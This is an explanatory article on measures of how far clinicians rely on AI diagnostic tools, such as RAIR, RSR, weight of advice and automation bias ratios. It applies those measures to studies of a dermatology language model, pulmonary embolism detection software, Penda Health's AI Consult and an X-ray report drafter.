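To calculate how far a tool changed a doctor's decisions, researchers need four facts about each case: the doctor's first answer, the tool's answer, the doctor's final answer and the correct answer. Sequential reading provides all four, but a hospital that records only final answers has to estimate reliance in other ways. If each of the three answers from the doctor and the tool is either right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Most measures of reliance divide the number of cases in some of these groups by the number in others.

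Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all four facts for 736 decisions. They built CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers questions, and cites the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed her own. Nobody told the physicians when CORA was wrong.

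Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. Together with the study's other counts, these figures give the size of all eight groups:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
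| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |

The physicians were more accurate with CORA than alone, but less accurate than CORA by itself, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

No group of physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. In the table, physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers for which CORA was also wrong. A second look alone should have led them to correct a few, so there is reason to doubt that it explains much of the improvement. But those questions may have been harder than the rest, and CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged physicians from changing theirs.

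### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the tool's ÷ all decisions.

In the CORA study, the physician and CORA were both right at the end in 577 decisions, so the agreement rate was at least 78%. It could have been as high as 87%, because both were wrong in another 61 decisions and may have chosen the same wrong option.

Most of this agreement existed before the physicians saw CORA's answer. In 473 decisions (64%), the physician's first answer and CORA's were both right, so a physician who never looked at CORA would still have matched it most of the time. If a doctor's agreement rate rises over several years, the doctor may have become better at the task, the tool may have improved, or the doctor may have begun to copy it.

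The switch rate leaves out cases in which the doctor agreed with the tool from the start:

switch rate = changes to the tool's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the tool's.

In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first and the other was wrong. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 127 of these, or 58%. (This leaves aside the 44 decisions in which both were wrong, and assumes that a physician who gave up a right answer after wrong advice took CORA's option rather than a third one.)

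The switch rate does not measure whether physicians were right to switch. CORA was right in 110 of the 127 switches. If the physicians had instead followed all 48 of its wrong answers and only 79 of its right ones, their switch rate would still have been 58%. But they would have ended the 219 decisions with 79 right answers, 62 fewer than the 141 they actually reached (110 corrected and 31 kept).

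### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a risk, a doctor can move part of the way towards the tool. The weight of advice measures how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, the tool puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. The weight she gave the advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Some researchers drop the minus signs, as in the version listed by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues in *Under what influence* (2026), which makes a move away from the advice look the same as a move towards it.

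The formula gives no value when the doctor's first estimate equals the tool's, although the advice may have made her more certain. It adds little for multiple-choice answers like those in the CORA study, where a physician either takes the tool's option or does not. It also doesn't show whether 0.25 was the right weight, which depends on how good the tool is and what the doctor already knew.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

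In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only cases where either the doctor's first decision or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the doctor was right.

RAIR = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

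RSR = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

For CORA, RAIR was 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6%. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who ignored CORA would have the reverse, so the two figures need to be read together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

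An older method ignores the first answer. It counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, and every wrong final answer after right advice as under-reliance. The two methods give very different pictures of the same physicians:

| | Older method | Schemmer's method |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 61 of 92 (66%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Under-reliance | 67 of 644 (10%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |

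In 44 of those 61 decisions, the physician was wrong before she saw CORA's answer, so she did not abandon a right answer because of CORA. The older method still counts them as over-reliance. It also makes under-reliance look rare, because its 644 decisions include 473 in which the physician already had the right answer. As a result, over-reliance looks like much the bigger problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer's, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

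RAIR and RSR together also leave out 517 of the 736 CORA decisions, including the six in which a physician gave up a right answer that CORA had confirmed. They don't show how common each kind of case is, either. RAIR is calculated from 171 decisions here and RSR from only 48, so one percentage point of RAIR represented more than three times as many correct answers as one point of RSR.

If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have got 644 answers right instead of 608, but their RSR would have been zero, which would have looked like extreme automation bias. Nobody would have caught CORA's 92 errors, some of which could matter far more than others in a real clinic.

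### What the pooled figures hide

A RAIR and an RSR of about 64% suggest physicians who were moderately good at both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues then split the decisions by whether the physician had judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's judgement | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
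| No citation supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Both groups differ from the average. When physicians perceived support for CORA's answer, they adopted most of its correct answers but also gave up 15 of 23 correct answers of their own. When they perceived no support, they rejected almost all of CORA's wrong answers but also most of its correct ones. Across all disagreements, they switched to CORA's answer 75% of the time when they perceived support and 25% of the time when they did not.

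Perceived support was a useful clue, but physicians gave it too much weight. When they disagreed with CORA, it was right 84% of the time if they saw support and still right 67% of the time if they saw none. As a result, they resisted 23 wrong answers, for a high RSR of 92.0%, but also turned down 33 right ones.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded, even when the passage doesn't establish that answer. The study does not prove that citations caused the physicians to defer to CORA. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and one who was already half persuaded may have been readier to find support in them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or missing citations.

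The RSR figures are also based on only 23 and 25 decisions, so a single decision changes each figure by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and 79.2% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Small denominators make it especially hard to track one doctor's reliance over time. The 48 decisions that count towards RSR came from 46 physicians, or about one each, which is too few to measure any individual's self-reliance, let alone whether it had changed a year later. Fewer decisions count when the tool is more accurate. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a doctor would get 70% of those right alone, she has to judge about 3,400 cases to produce 48 that count.

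### Ratios of harm to benefit

Another family of measures, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, expresses the same counts as ratios. Technological impact compares errors with and without the tool:

technological impact = odds of an error without the tool ÷ odds of an error with it.

The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. For CORA, the odds fell from 215 ÷ 521 to 128 ÷ 608, which gives a technological impact of about 2. Any value above 1 means errors became less likely.

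Two further ratios cover the cases in which doctor and tool disagreed:

automation bias ratio ≈ right answers lost after wrong advice ÷ right answers kept despite it

algorithmic aversion ratio ≈ wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ wrong answers corrected after it

The full formulas replace each count *n* with the odds *n* ÷ (*N* − *n*), where *N* is the total number of decisions. This usually changes the result only slightly. For CORA, the automation bias ratio is about 0.54 and the aversion ratio is about 0.51.

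*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used these ratios to study 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. The participants classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear. They then saw the same images in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three images.

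| | Medical students | Up to 5 years' experience | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological impact | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Algorithmic aversion ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on the three images with wrong advice, before and after | 35% → 17% | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |

The more experienced physicians kept more of their right answers and corrected more of their wrong ones than the students did, so the groups did not differ simply in how willing they were to change an answer.

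The most experienced group's accuracy on the three images fell by 20 percentage points, but Hedman and colleagues concluded that wrong advice did not mislead this group, whose automation bias ratio was below 1. A ratio of 1 means that doctors lose as many right answers as they keep, which is an RSR of about 50%. A ratio of 0.9 is only slightly better. Campagner and colleagues write that a ratio of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0, but their own formula gives 50%.

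Participants lost some right answers for reasons other than the advice. They abandoned 9% of their right answers even when the supposed AI agreed with them, presumably because they judged the same image differently the second time. They abandoned 54% when it disagreed, so inconsistency is unlikely to account for most of the losses. But the three images with wrong advice were harder than the others, with an unaided accuracy of 41% against 67%, and doctors are probably less consistent on hard images. The technological impact is also approximate, because the study's counts for the eight groups imply an accuracy of 70% with the tool, while the reported figure is 75%.

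### Measuring influence beyond chance

To separate a tool's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway, Campagner and colleagues applied 14 measures to four earlier studies of doctors reading knee MRI scans, spine X-rays, heart tracings (ECGs) and endoscopy videos. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the participants in their four study descriptions add up to 314.

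Their influence index is the change in agreement after the doctor sees the advice:

influence index = chance-adjusted agreement after the advice − chance-adjusted agreement before it.

Chance adjustment matters because two readers who call most scans normal will often agree even if neither looks carefully. On the adjusted scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of agreement expected by chance.

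A second measure, appropriate influence, asks whether doctors used the advice well. It starts from the share of decisions that count as appropriate reliance. These include every case in which the doctor corrected a wrong answer or kept a right one against wrong advice. When doctor and tool agreed throughout, a case counts only if the doctor became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The measure then compares this share with the share expected by chance:

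appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed share) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance).

| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Changes to the tool's answer, as a share of all advice | 3% | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Algorithmic aversion ratio | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
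| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The MRI and X-ray studies show why agreement is a poor guide to reliance. Their agreement rates are almost identical, but the radiologists reading MRI scans hardly ever changed their answers, while the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed theirs after about a fifth of the advice. When the advice was right and their own answer was wrong, the radiologists kept about seven wrong answers for every one they corrected. However, the X-ray figures come from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each, and the MRI study's influence index was slightly positive in every subgroup even though it was zero overall.

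Appropriate influence is harder to interpret. It was negative in the X-ray study even though the tool halved the orthopaedists' odds of an error. This may be partly because the score depends on changes in confidence. When a doctor is right and the tool agrees, the score rises only if the doctor becomes more confident, which is impossible for a doctor who was already fully confident. A low score can therefore mean that experts ignored good advice or that they seldom needed it.

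### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

A doctor can lose accuracy because she follows a tool too often or too seldom, or because she follows it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of loss. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which is the same as the switch rate. It then compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information.

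The comparison needs four scores:

- the baseline, which is the better of the human's score alone and the AI's score alone
- the benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score
- the constrained benchmark, which is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI as often as the real people did
- the real people's score

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments.

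The CORA counts allow a rough version of this calculation. Suppose the ideal physician always knows who is right when she and CORA disagree.

| | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Benchmark: ideal physician | 692 | 94.0% |
| Constrained benchmark: ideal physician who switches to CORA 127 times | 648 | 88.0% |
| Real physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |

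The ideal physician switches to CORA's answer in 171 of the 219 disagreements, or 78%, and fails only on the 44 questions that both she and CORA got wrong. The real physicians switched in 58%, so by this standard they under-relied on it. Switching too rarely lowered their accuracy by 6.0 percentage points, and poor discrimination between when to switch and when not to lowered it by another 5.4.

No real physician could always know who was right, so this benchmark is too high and the exact split is uncertain. Guo and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a more cautious one. If physicians instead had no way to tell from the question who was right, their best policy would be to follow CORA in every disagreement, so their 58% would still be too low.

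Guo and colleagues reanalysed three non-medical experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help and followed its advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. Following it too often lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. The original researchers had suspected that over-reliance was the reason explanations did not help.

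The distinction also matters because, when a tool is usually right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

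Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's definition leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. That is a fair criticism of the reliance level alone, but the discrimination loss covers those cases. Guo's framework also suits medicine better because researchers can weight errors by severity, whereas RAIR and RSR count a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy equally. However, somebody has to decide how much worse the missed melanoma is, and the benchmark can be hard to estimate when each patient is different.

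### Do these scores measure what doctors need?

All these calculations assume that the doctor and the tool answer the same question. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this is often untrue in clinics. They criticise researchers for concentrating on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task ("TRAP").

A score that records only acceptance or rejection doesn't capture when doctors use part of a recommendation. The tool may also have a different role in practice than in the experiment. For example, advice that impressed doctors in a test doesn't help them if it appears after they have entered the order.

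Diagnosis is usually only one step in a patient's care. An experiment may record that a wrong suggestion misled a doctor, even though in a clinic the same suggestion might have led her to order a test that revealed the correct diagnosis. Doctors also find unplanned uses for AI, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague. A tool could be valuable for these purposes without improving diagnosis.

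Much of this criticism applies to the CORA study. Its physicians could choose an option but could not examine the skin, take a sample or ask the patient to return in a week. The 17 right answers they abandoned after wrong advice are therefore not equivalent to 17 harmed patients.

Researchers can meet part of the objection by scoring decisions that bear more directly on the patient's care. Hedman and colleagues also grouped the diagnoses into acute infection and everything else, because that distinction guides whether to prescribe antibiotics. For a long written answer, researchers could score each claim separately, so that a doctor who accepted the drug but rejected the dose would get credit for both choices. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves would keep reliance measures but make the experiments more realistic, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words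 instead of accepting or rejecting the tool's.

Measuring a tool's usefulness also can't replace these calculations. CORA improved the accuracy of 37 of the 46 physicians and lowered that of only one, so most would have had good reason to call it helpful. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a right one in 15 of 23 cases, which neither their opinions nor their average score would have revealed.

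A more practical weakness is that researchers have seldom tested these measures on doctors or over long periods. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants, and that few researchers had examined how reliance develops over time.

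## Do doctors agree with an AI tool more the longer they use it?

Most experiments on reliance end within a day, before a doctor has time to learn where a tool goes wrong or to tire of checking it. Hospital records cover longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a large US health system through five years of using software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. After the first year, radiologists rejected far fewer of the software's findings, but the records don't show why.

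### Fewer rejected flags

Between 2012 and 2024, the 389 radiologists in the study read 117,063 scans ordered for suspected clots. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. The three largest, which supplied about 75% of the scans, started using it within two weeks of each other.

When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert previews the most suspicious image, with a heat map over the suspected clot. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. The software rarely changed what a radiologist read first, because the typical radiologist had opened 99.7% of flagged scans before the alert arrived. It worked more like a second opinion during the examination. The hospital recorded only the radiologist's final diagnosis, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from these data.

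The researchers had both the software's result and the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans:

| Software | Radiologist | Share of scans | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 8.92% | 4,800 |
| Clot | No clot | 1.74% | 940 |
| No clot | Clot | 1.57% | 850 |
| No clot | No clot | 87.77% | 47,300 |

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the software's positive flags but only about 2% of its negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But radiologists overrode the software a similar number of times in each direction, about 940 and 850. The percentages differ so much mainly because the software found no clot in almost nine of every ten scans.

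Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI tool's positive flags in the first year and 12% to 13% by year two, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Scans from emergency departments showed the same pattern. Radiologists disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

Agreement may start at a different level in other hospitals. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, another US health system, where radiologists and Aidoc's software agreed on 93.75% of positive scans. If "positive" refers to the software's result, radiologists there rejected about 6% of flags, half the rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found in later years. The Northwell figure is an average over 18 months, so it does not show whether agreement was rising.

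### Why the rejection rate cannot identify the cause

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned to recognise the right ones, or because they checked less and deferred more. Suppose that a share *p* of the flags are right, and that radiologists accept a share *a* of the right flags and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Then

rejection rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

The left-hand term covers correct flags that radiologists reject, and the right-hand term covers incorrect flags they reject. The hospital's records contain only the total.

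The rejection rate can fall by the same amount whether radiologists get better at recognising right flags or defer more to the software, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of flags are right, and that in the first year radiologists accept 75% of the right flags and 25% of the wrong ones. They reject 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of all flags. If they learn to recognise right flags, they might accept 95% of them and still accept 25% of the wrong ones, and the rejection rate would fall to 12%. If they defer more to the software, they might accept 90% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones, and the rejection rate would also fall to 12%.

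For every 1,000 flags, the illustration gives these results:

| | Flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Later, after learning | 120 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Later, with more deference | 120 | 90 | 70 | 160 |

When radiologists defer more to the software, 45 more patients receive a false diagnosis and perhaps blood thinners they don't need. But radiologists also dismiss 135 fewer real clots, so they make fewer errors in total than in the first year. A hospital's overall accuracy could therefore improve while its radiologists become worse at catching the software's mistakes.

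The rejection rate could also fall without any change in how radiologists judge flags. Suppose they always accept 95% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones. When 70% of flags are correct, they reject about 30% of all flags, and when 92% are correct, they reject about 12%. A software update could raise the share of correct flags, and so could an increase in the share of patients who have clots.

The researchers had no independent reference standard, so they could not measure *p* in any year. They cite a review of similar software that found an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If 10% of patients had clots, software with that accuracy would flag about 21% of scans, and only 41% of those flags would be correct. The software in this study flagged about 11% of scans, so it probably raised fewer false alarms than the average software in the review, but its accuracy at these hospitals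 is unknown.

### Clues from diagnoses, deaths and later scans

Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.11% of scans before the sites introduced the software and 10.25% afterwards, and the monthly rate showed no visible change. Either learning or deference should have led them to diagnose more clots. The software flagged about 11 of every 100 scans, so a drop of 18 percentage points in the rejection rate should have added about 2 diagnoses per 100 scans.

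Something must have offset the expected increase. Emergency departments supplied 56% of scans before the software arrived and 75% afterwards, so the later patients may have differed in how often they had clots. Or the software may have produced fewer of the flags that radiologists used to reject. Agreement would then have risen without radiologists changing their minds about any kind of scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the software's core functions stayed the same, which counts against this explanation but does not rule out smaller changes in its accuracy.

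Death rates are even less informative. Thirty-day mortality rose from 4.34% before the software was introduced to 5.13% afterwards, and one-year mortality rose from 11.71% to 11.84%. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. The 30-day increase is about five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the pandemic and the growing share of emergency patients could. The extra accepted flags affected only about 2 in 100 scans, so even if accepting them had prevented or caused a death in one in ten of those patients, mortality would have changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

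Later scans give some evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. Doctors scanned 1,375 patients again within 30 days. Among those whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, the software and the radiologist both found no clot on the second scan in 65.4% of cases (about 17 of 26 patients), and both found one in 30.8% (about 8). Some rejected flags may therefore have been right, but a clot can also form or dissolve between scans, and doctors are more likely to repeat a scan if a patient remains ill.

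The 187 radiologists had about 26 repeat scans among them, too few to teach them much about their mistakes. But a radiologist can also learn from the image itself. Contrast dye makes healthy blood vessels look white, so a clot appears as a darker area inside a white vessel, and the heat map shows her where to look. If she examined each flagged spot, she could discover that the software was marking clots she would have overlooked.

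There was probably room for such learning. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. If the radiologists in this health system began the same way, many of the flags they rejected in the first year were correct, and they would have done better to accept more of them.

Workload gives some reason to suspect deference instead. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the software arrived and 10.4 afterwards, which may have left less time to check each flag. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis hardly changed, from 3.57 hours to 3.72, but most of that time is probably spent waiting rather than reading the scan. If fatigue made radiologists defer, they should have rejected fewer flags at night. They did reject fewer, 15.4% on night shifts compared with 18.5% on day shifts, but the difference is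 small enough to be due to chance.

### What hovering over an alert can reveal

The software also recorded whether a radiologist moved her pointer over the preview image before signing her report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Group | Average share of alerts with a hover | Flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest hovers | 8.3% | 80.9% |
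| Second group | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third group | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Most hovers | 44.5% | 80.8% |

The researchers suggest that radiologists who seldom hovered over the preview bypassed the alerts and relied on their own judgment, while those who hovered most looked closely and found reasons to reject some flags. The data also fit the reverse explanation, that a radiologist looks at the preview because she already doubts the flag. A radiologist who never uses the preview may still have examined the full scan carefully.

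Hovers are also a crude measure of checking, because the records list every hover as lasting exactly one minute, whether it was a quick glance or a long inspection. The researchers report each radiologist's average over the whole period rather than year by year, so we can't tell whether hovers became rarer as acceptance rose. That would have been some evidence that radiologists were checking less.

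### Differences between radiologists

Rejection rates varied widely among radiologists. The researchers ranked radiologists each year by the share of flags they rejected. The radiologist at the 95th percentile, who rejected a larger share than 95% of her colleagues, rejected about 65% in the first year, 30% in the second and 50% in the fifth. The median rate fell from about 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists at the upper end may have come to defer too much and then returned to more independent judgment.

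Chance could produce much of this spread because most radiologists saw few flags. After the software arrived, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which would have included about seven flags in a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags and had the same 12% chance of rejecting each one, about 41% of them would reject none. The radiologist at the 95th percentile would reject two of seven, or 29%, which is very close to the 30% found in year two.

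The later rise to 50% could reflect real resistance to the software, or more radiologists seeing only a few flags. A radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The radiologist at the 95th percentile may also be a different person each year, so the yearly figures do not show how any individual changed.

Staff turnover can change the average rejection rate even if no radiologist treats flags differently. If two radiologists see equal numbers of flags, and one rejects 50% and the other 10%, the average is 30%. If the first then cuts her hours and reads only 5% of the flags, the average falls to 12%, although both reject flags at the same rates as before. Few radiologists in this health system can have contributed throughout, because those active after the software arrived read scans for suspected clots in only about 20 separate months on average.

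The mix of sites also changed, because five of the eight introduced the software later than the others. Staff at those five may have heard about it from colleagues before using it. The yearly figures are simple averages, so a site with 2,625 scans may have counted as much as one with 47,175.

The company also improved the software's interface during these years by connecting the alerts more closely to the queue and the image viewer. A more prominent alert might lead radiologists to accept more flags, whether right or wrong, while easier access to the marked image might help them tell right flags from wrong ones. Fear of liability could also have lowered the rejection rate, even among radiologists who had learned nothing and trusted the software no more than before.

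Personal characteristics explained little of the variation. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. A difference this large would arise by chance fewer than four times in 100, but the researchers tested several characteristics, which made a chance finding more likely. Experience had no clear effect. Radiologists who had graduated at least 21 years earlier accepted 80.6% of flags, compared with 87.2% for those who had graduated 6 to 10 years earlier, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped mainly when the AI was wrong. If wrong flags were rare in the hospital, even a large benefit from experience would barely change the overall rejection rate.

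### Warnings that clinicians learn to avoid

Software that comments on a clinician's own work can provide better evidence of learning. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses one such tool, AI Consult. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Whenever an officer completes a section of a patient's record, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

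The tool responds with one of three colours. Green means it found no concern. Yellow means it has advice that the officer can choose to read. Red means it has a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change her decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

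With an earlier version of Penda's tool, officers had to click a button to request feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used that version in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The new version checked every visit automatically.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. AI Consult also analysed notes from clinicians without access but showed them nothing, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

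Among clinicians with access, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. A visit started red when the tool flagged what the clinician had first entered on her own. The fall suggests that clinicians remembered earlier advice and applied it before the next warning appeared. If they had relied on the tool only to catch their mistakes, correcting each one after a warning, visits would have started red as often as before.

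Part of the fall may have come from changes to the tool. During the first month, Penda adjusted GPT-4o's instructions to reduce unnecessary warnings, such as those about tests its clinics did not offer. Clinicians may also have learned how to avoid warnings. For example, missing vital signs, such as blood pressure, trigger a red warning until the clinician records them. Recording them is good practice, but it does not show that the clinician has become better at diagnosis.

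Ratings by outside physicians suggest that the benefit went beyond record-keeping. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. The tool was running during those visits, so the lower error rates reflect both what clinicians had learned and corrections they made after warnings. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

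A separate measure is the share of visits "left in red", Penda's term for visits in which the tool's last response about at least one part was red. The clinician may not have read the warning, or may have read it and disagreed. Clinicians with access to the warnings had received training at the start, but in the first month they left only slightly fewer visits in red than clinicians who never saw the warnings.

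Penda then began to encourage the clinicians. Colleagues coached them every week, and managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell substantially. Korom and colleagues attribute the fall to this campaign, which is plausible because the rate had changed little beforehand. But the campaign covered all clinicians with access to the tool, so the study cannot show how much the rate would have fallen with more experience alone.

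The campaign also shows that a manager can raise agreement without checking whether each warning is right. Penda had reviewed its red warnings and judged them generally high-quality, so it had reason to want clinicians to follow them. If the warnings had been poor, the same rankings would have rewarded clinicians for following bad advice.

A hypothetical clinic shows why both rates matter. At first, 45 of every 100 visits start red and 40 end red, so clinicians resolve 5 of 45 warnings, or 11%. A year later, only 20 visits end red. If 45 still start red, clinicians now resolve 25 of 45 warnings, or 56%. If only 30 start red, they resolve 10 of 30, or 33%. Clinicians in the second case would seem less willing to accept advice than those in the first, although they needed it less often.

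Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult again between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would make its benefit harder to detect.

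An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red warnings and how officers responded to them. It rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in 28.4% of cases. Because little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices must have involved good advice that officers did not fully follow.

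Under-reliance therefore seems to have remained the larger problem at Penda, even after its campaign to increase agreement. However, some officers in the trial may have been new to the tool. The panel's figures also combine the whole trial, so they do not show whether officers followed more advice in July than in April.

### Shorter readings and fewer edits

Agreement can also rise within a single experiment. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues asked five radiologists to read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. The research software KARA-CXR drafted a description of each X-ray for the radiologists to approve or revise. Average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

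The share of drafts that the radiologists approved without changes also rose, from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers called this share "acceptability" and interpreted its rise as a sign of growing confidence in the drafts.

Acceptability could also have risen because the X-rays at the end were easier. Radiologists approved drafts more often for normal X-rays (68.9%) than for abnormal ones (52.6%). If those rates had stayed constant, the proportion of normal X-rays would have had to rise from about 12% to 47% to explain the whole increase. Such a large change seems unlikely, so the radiologists probably became more willing to approve drafts.

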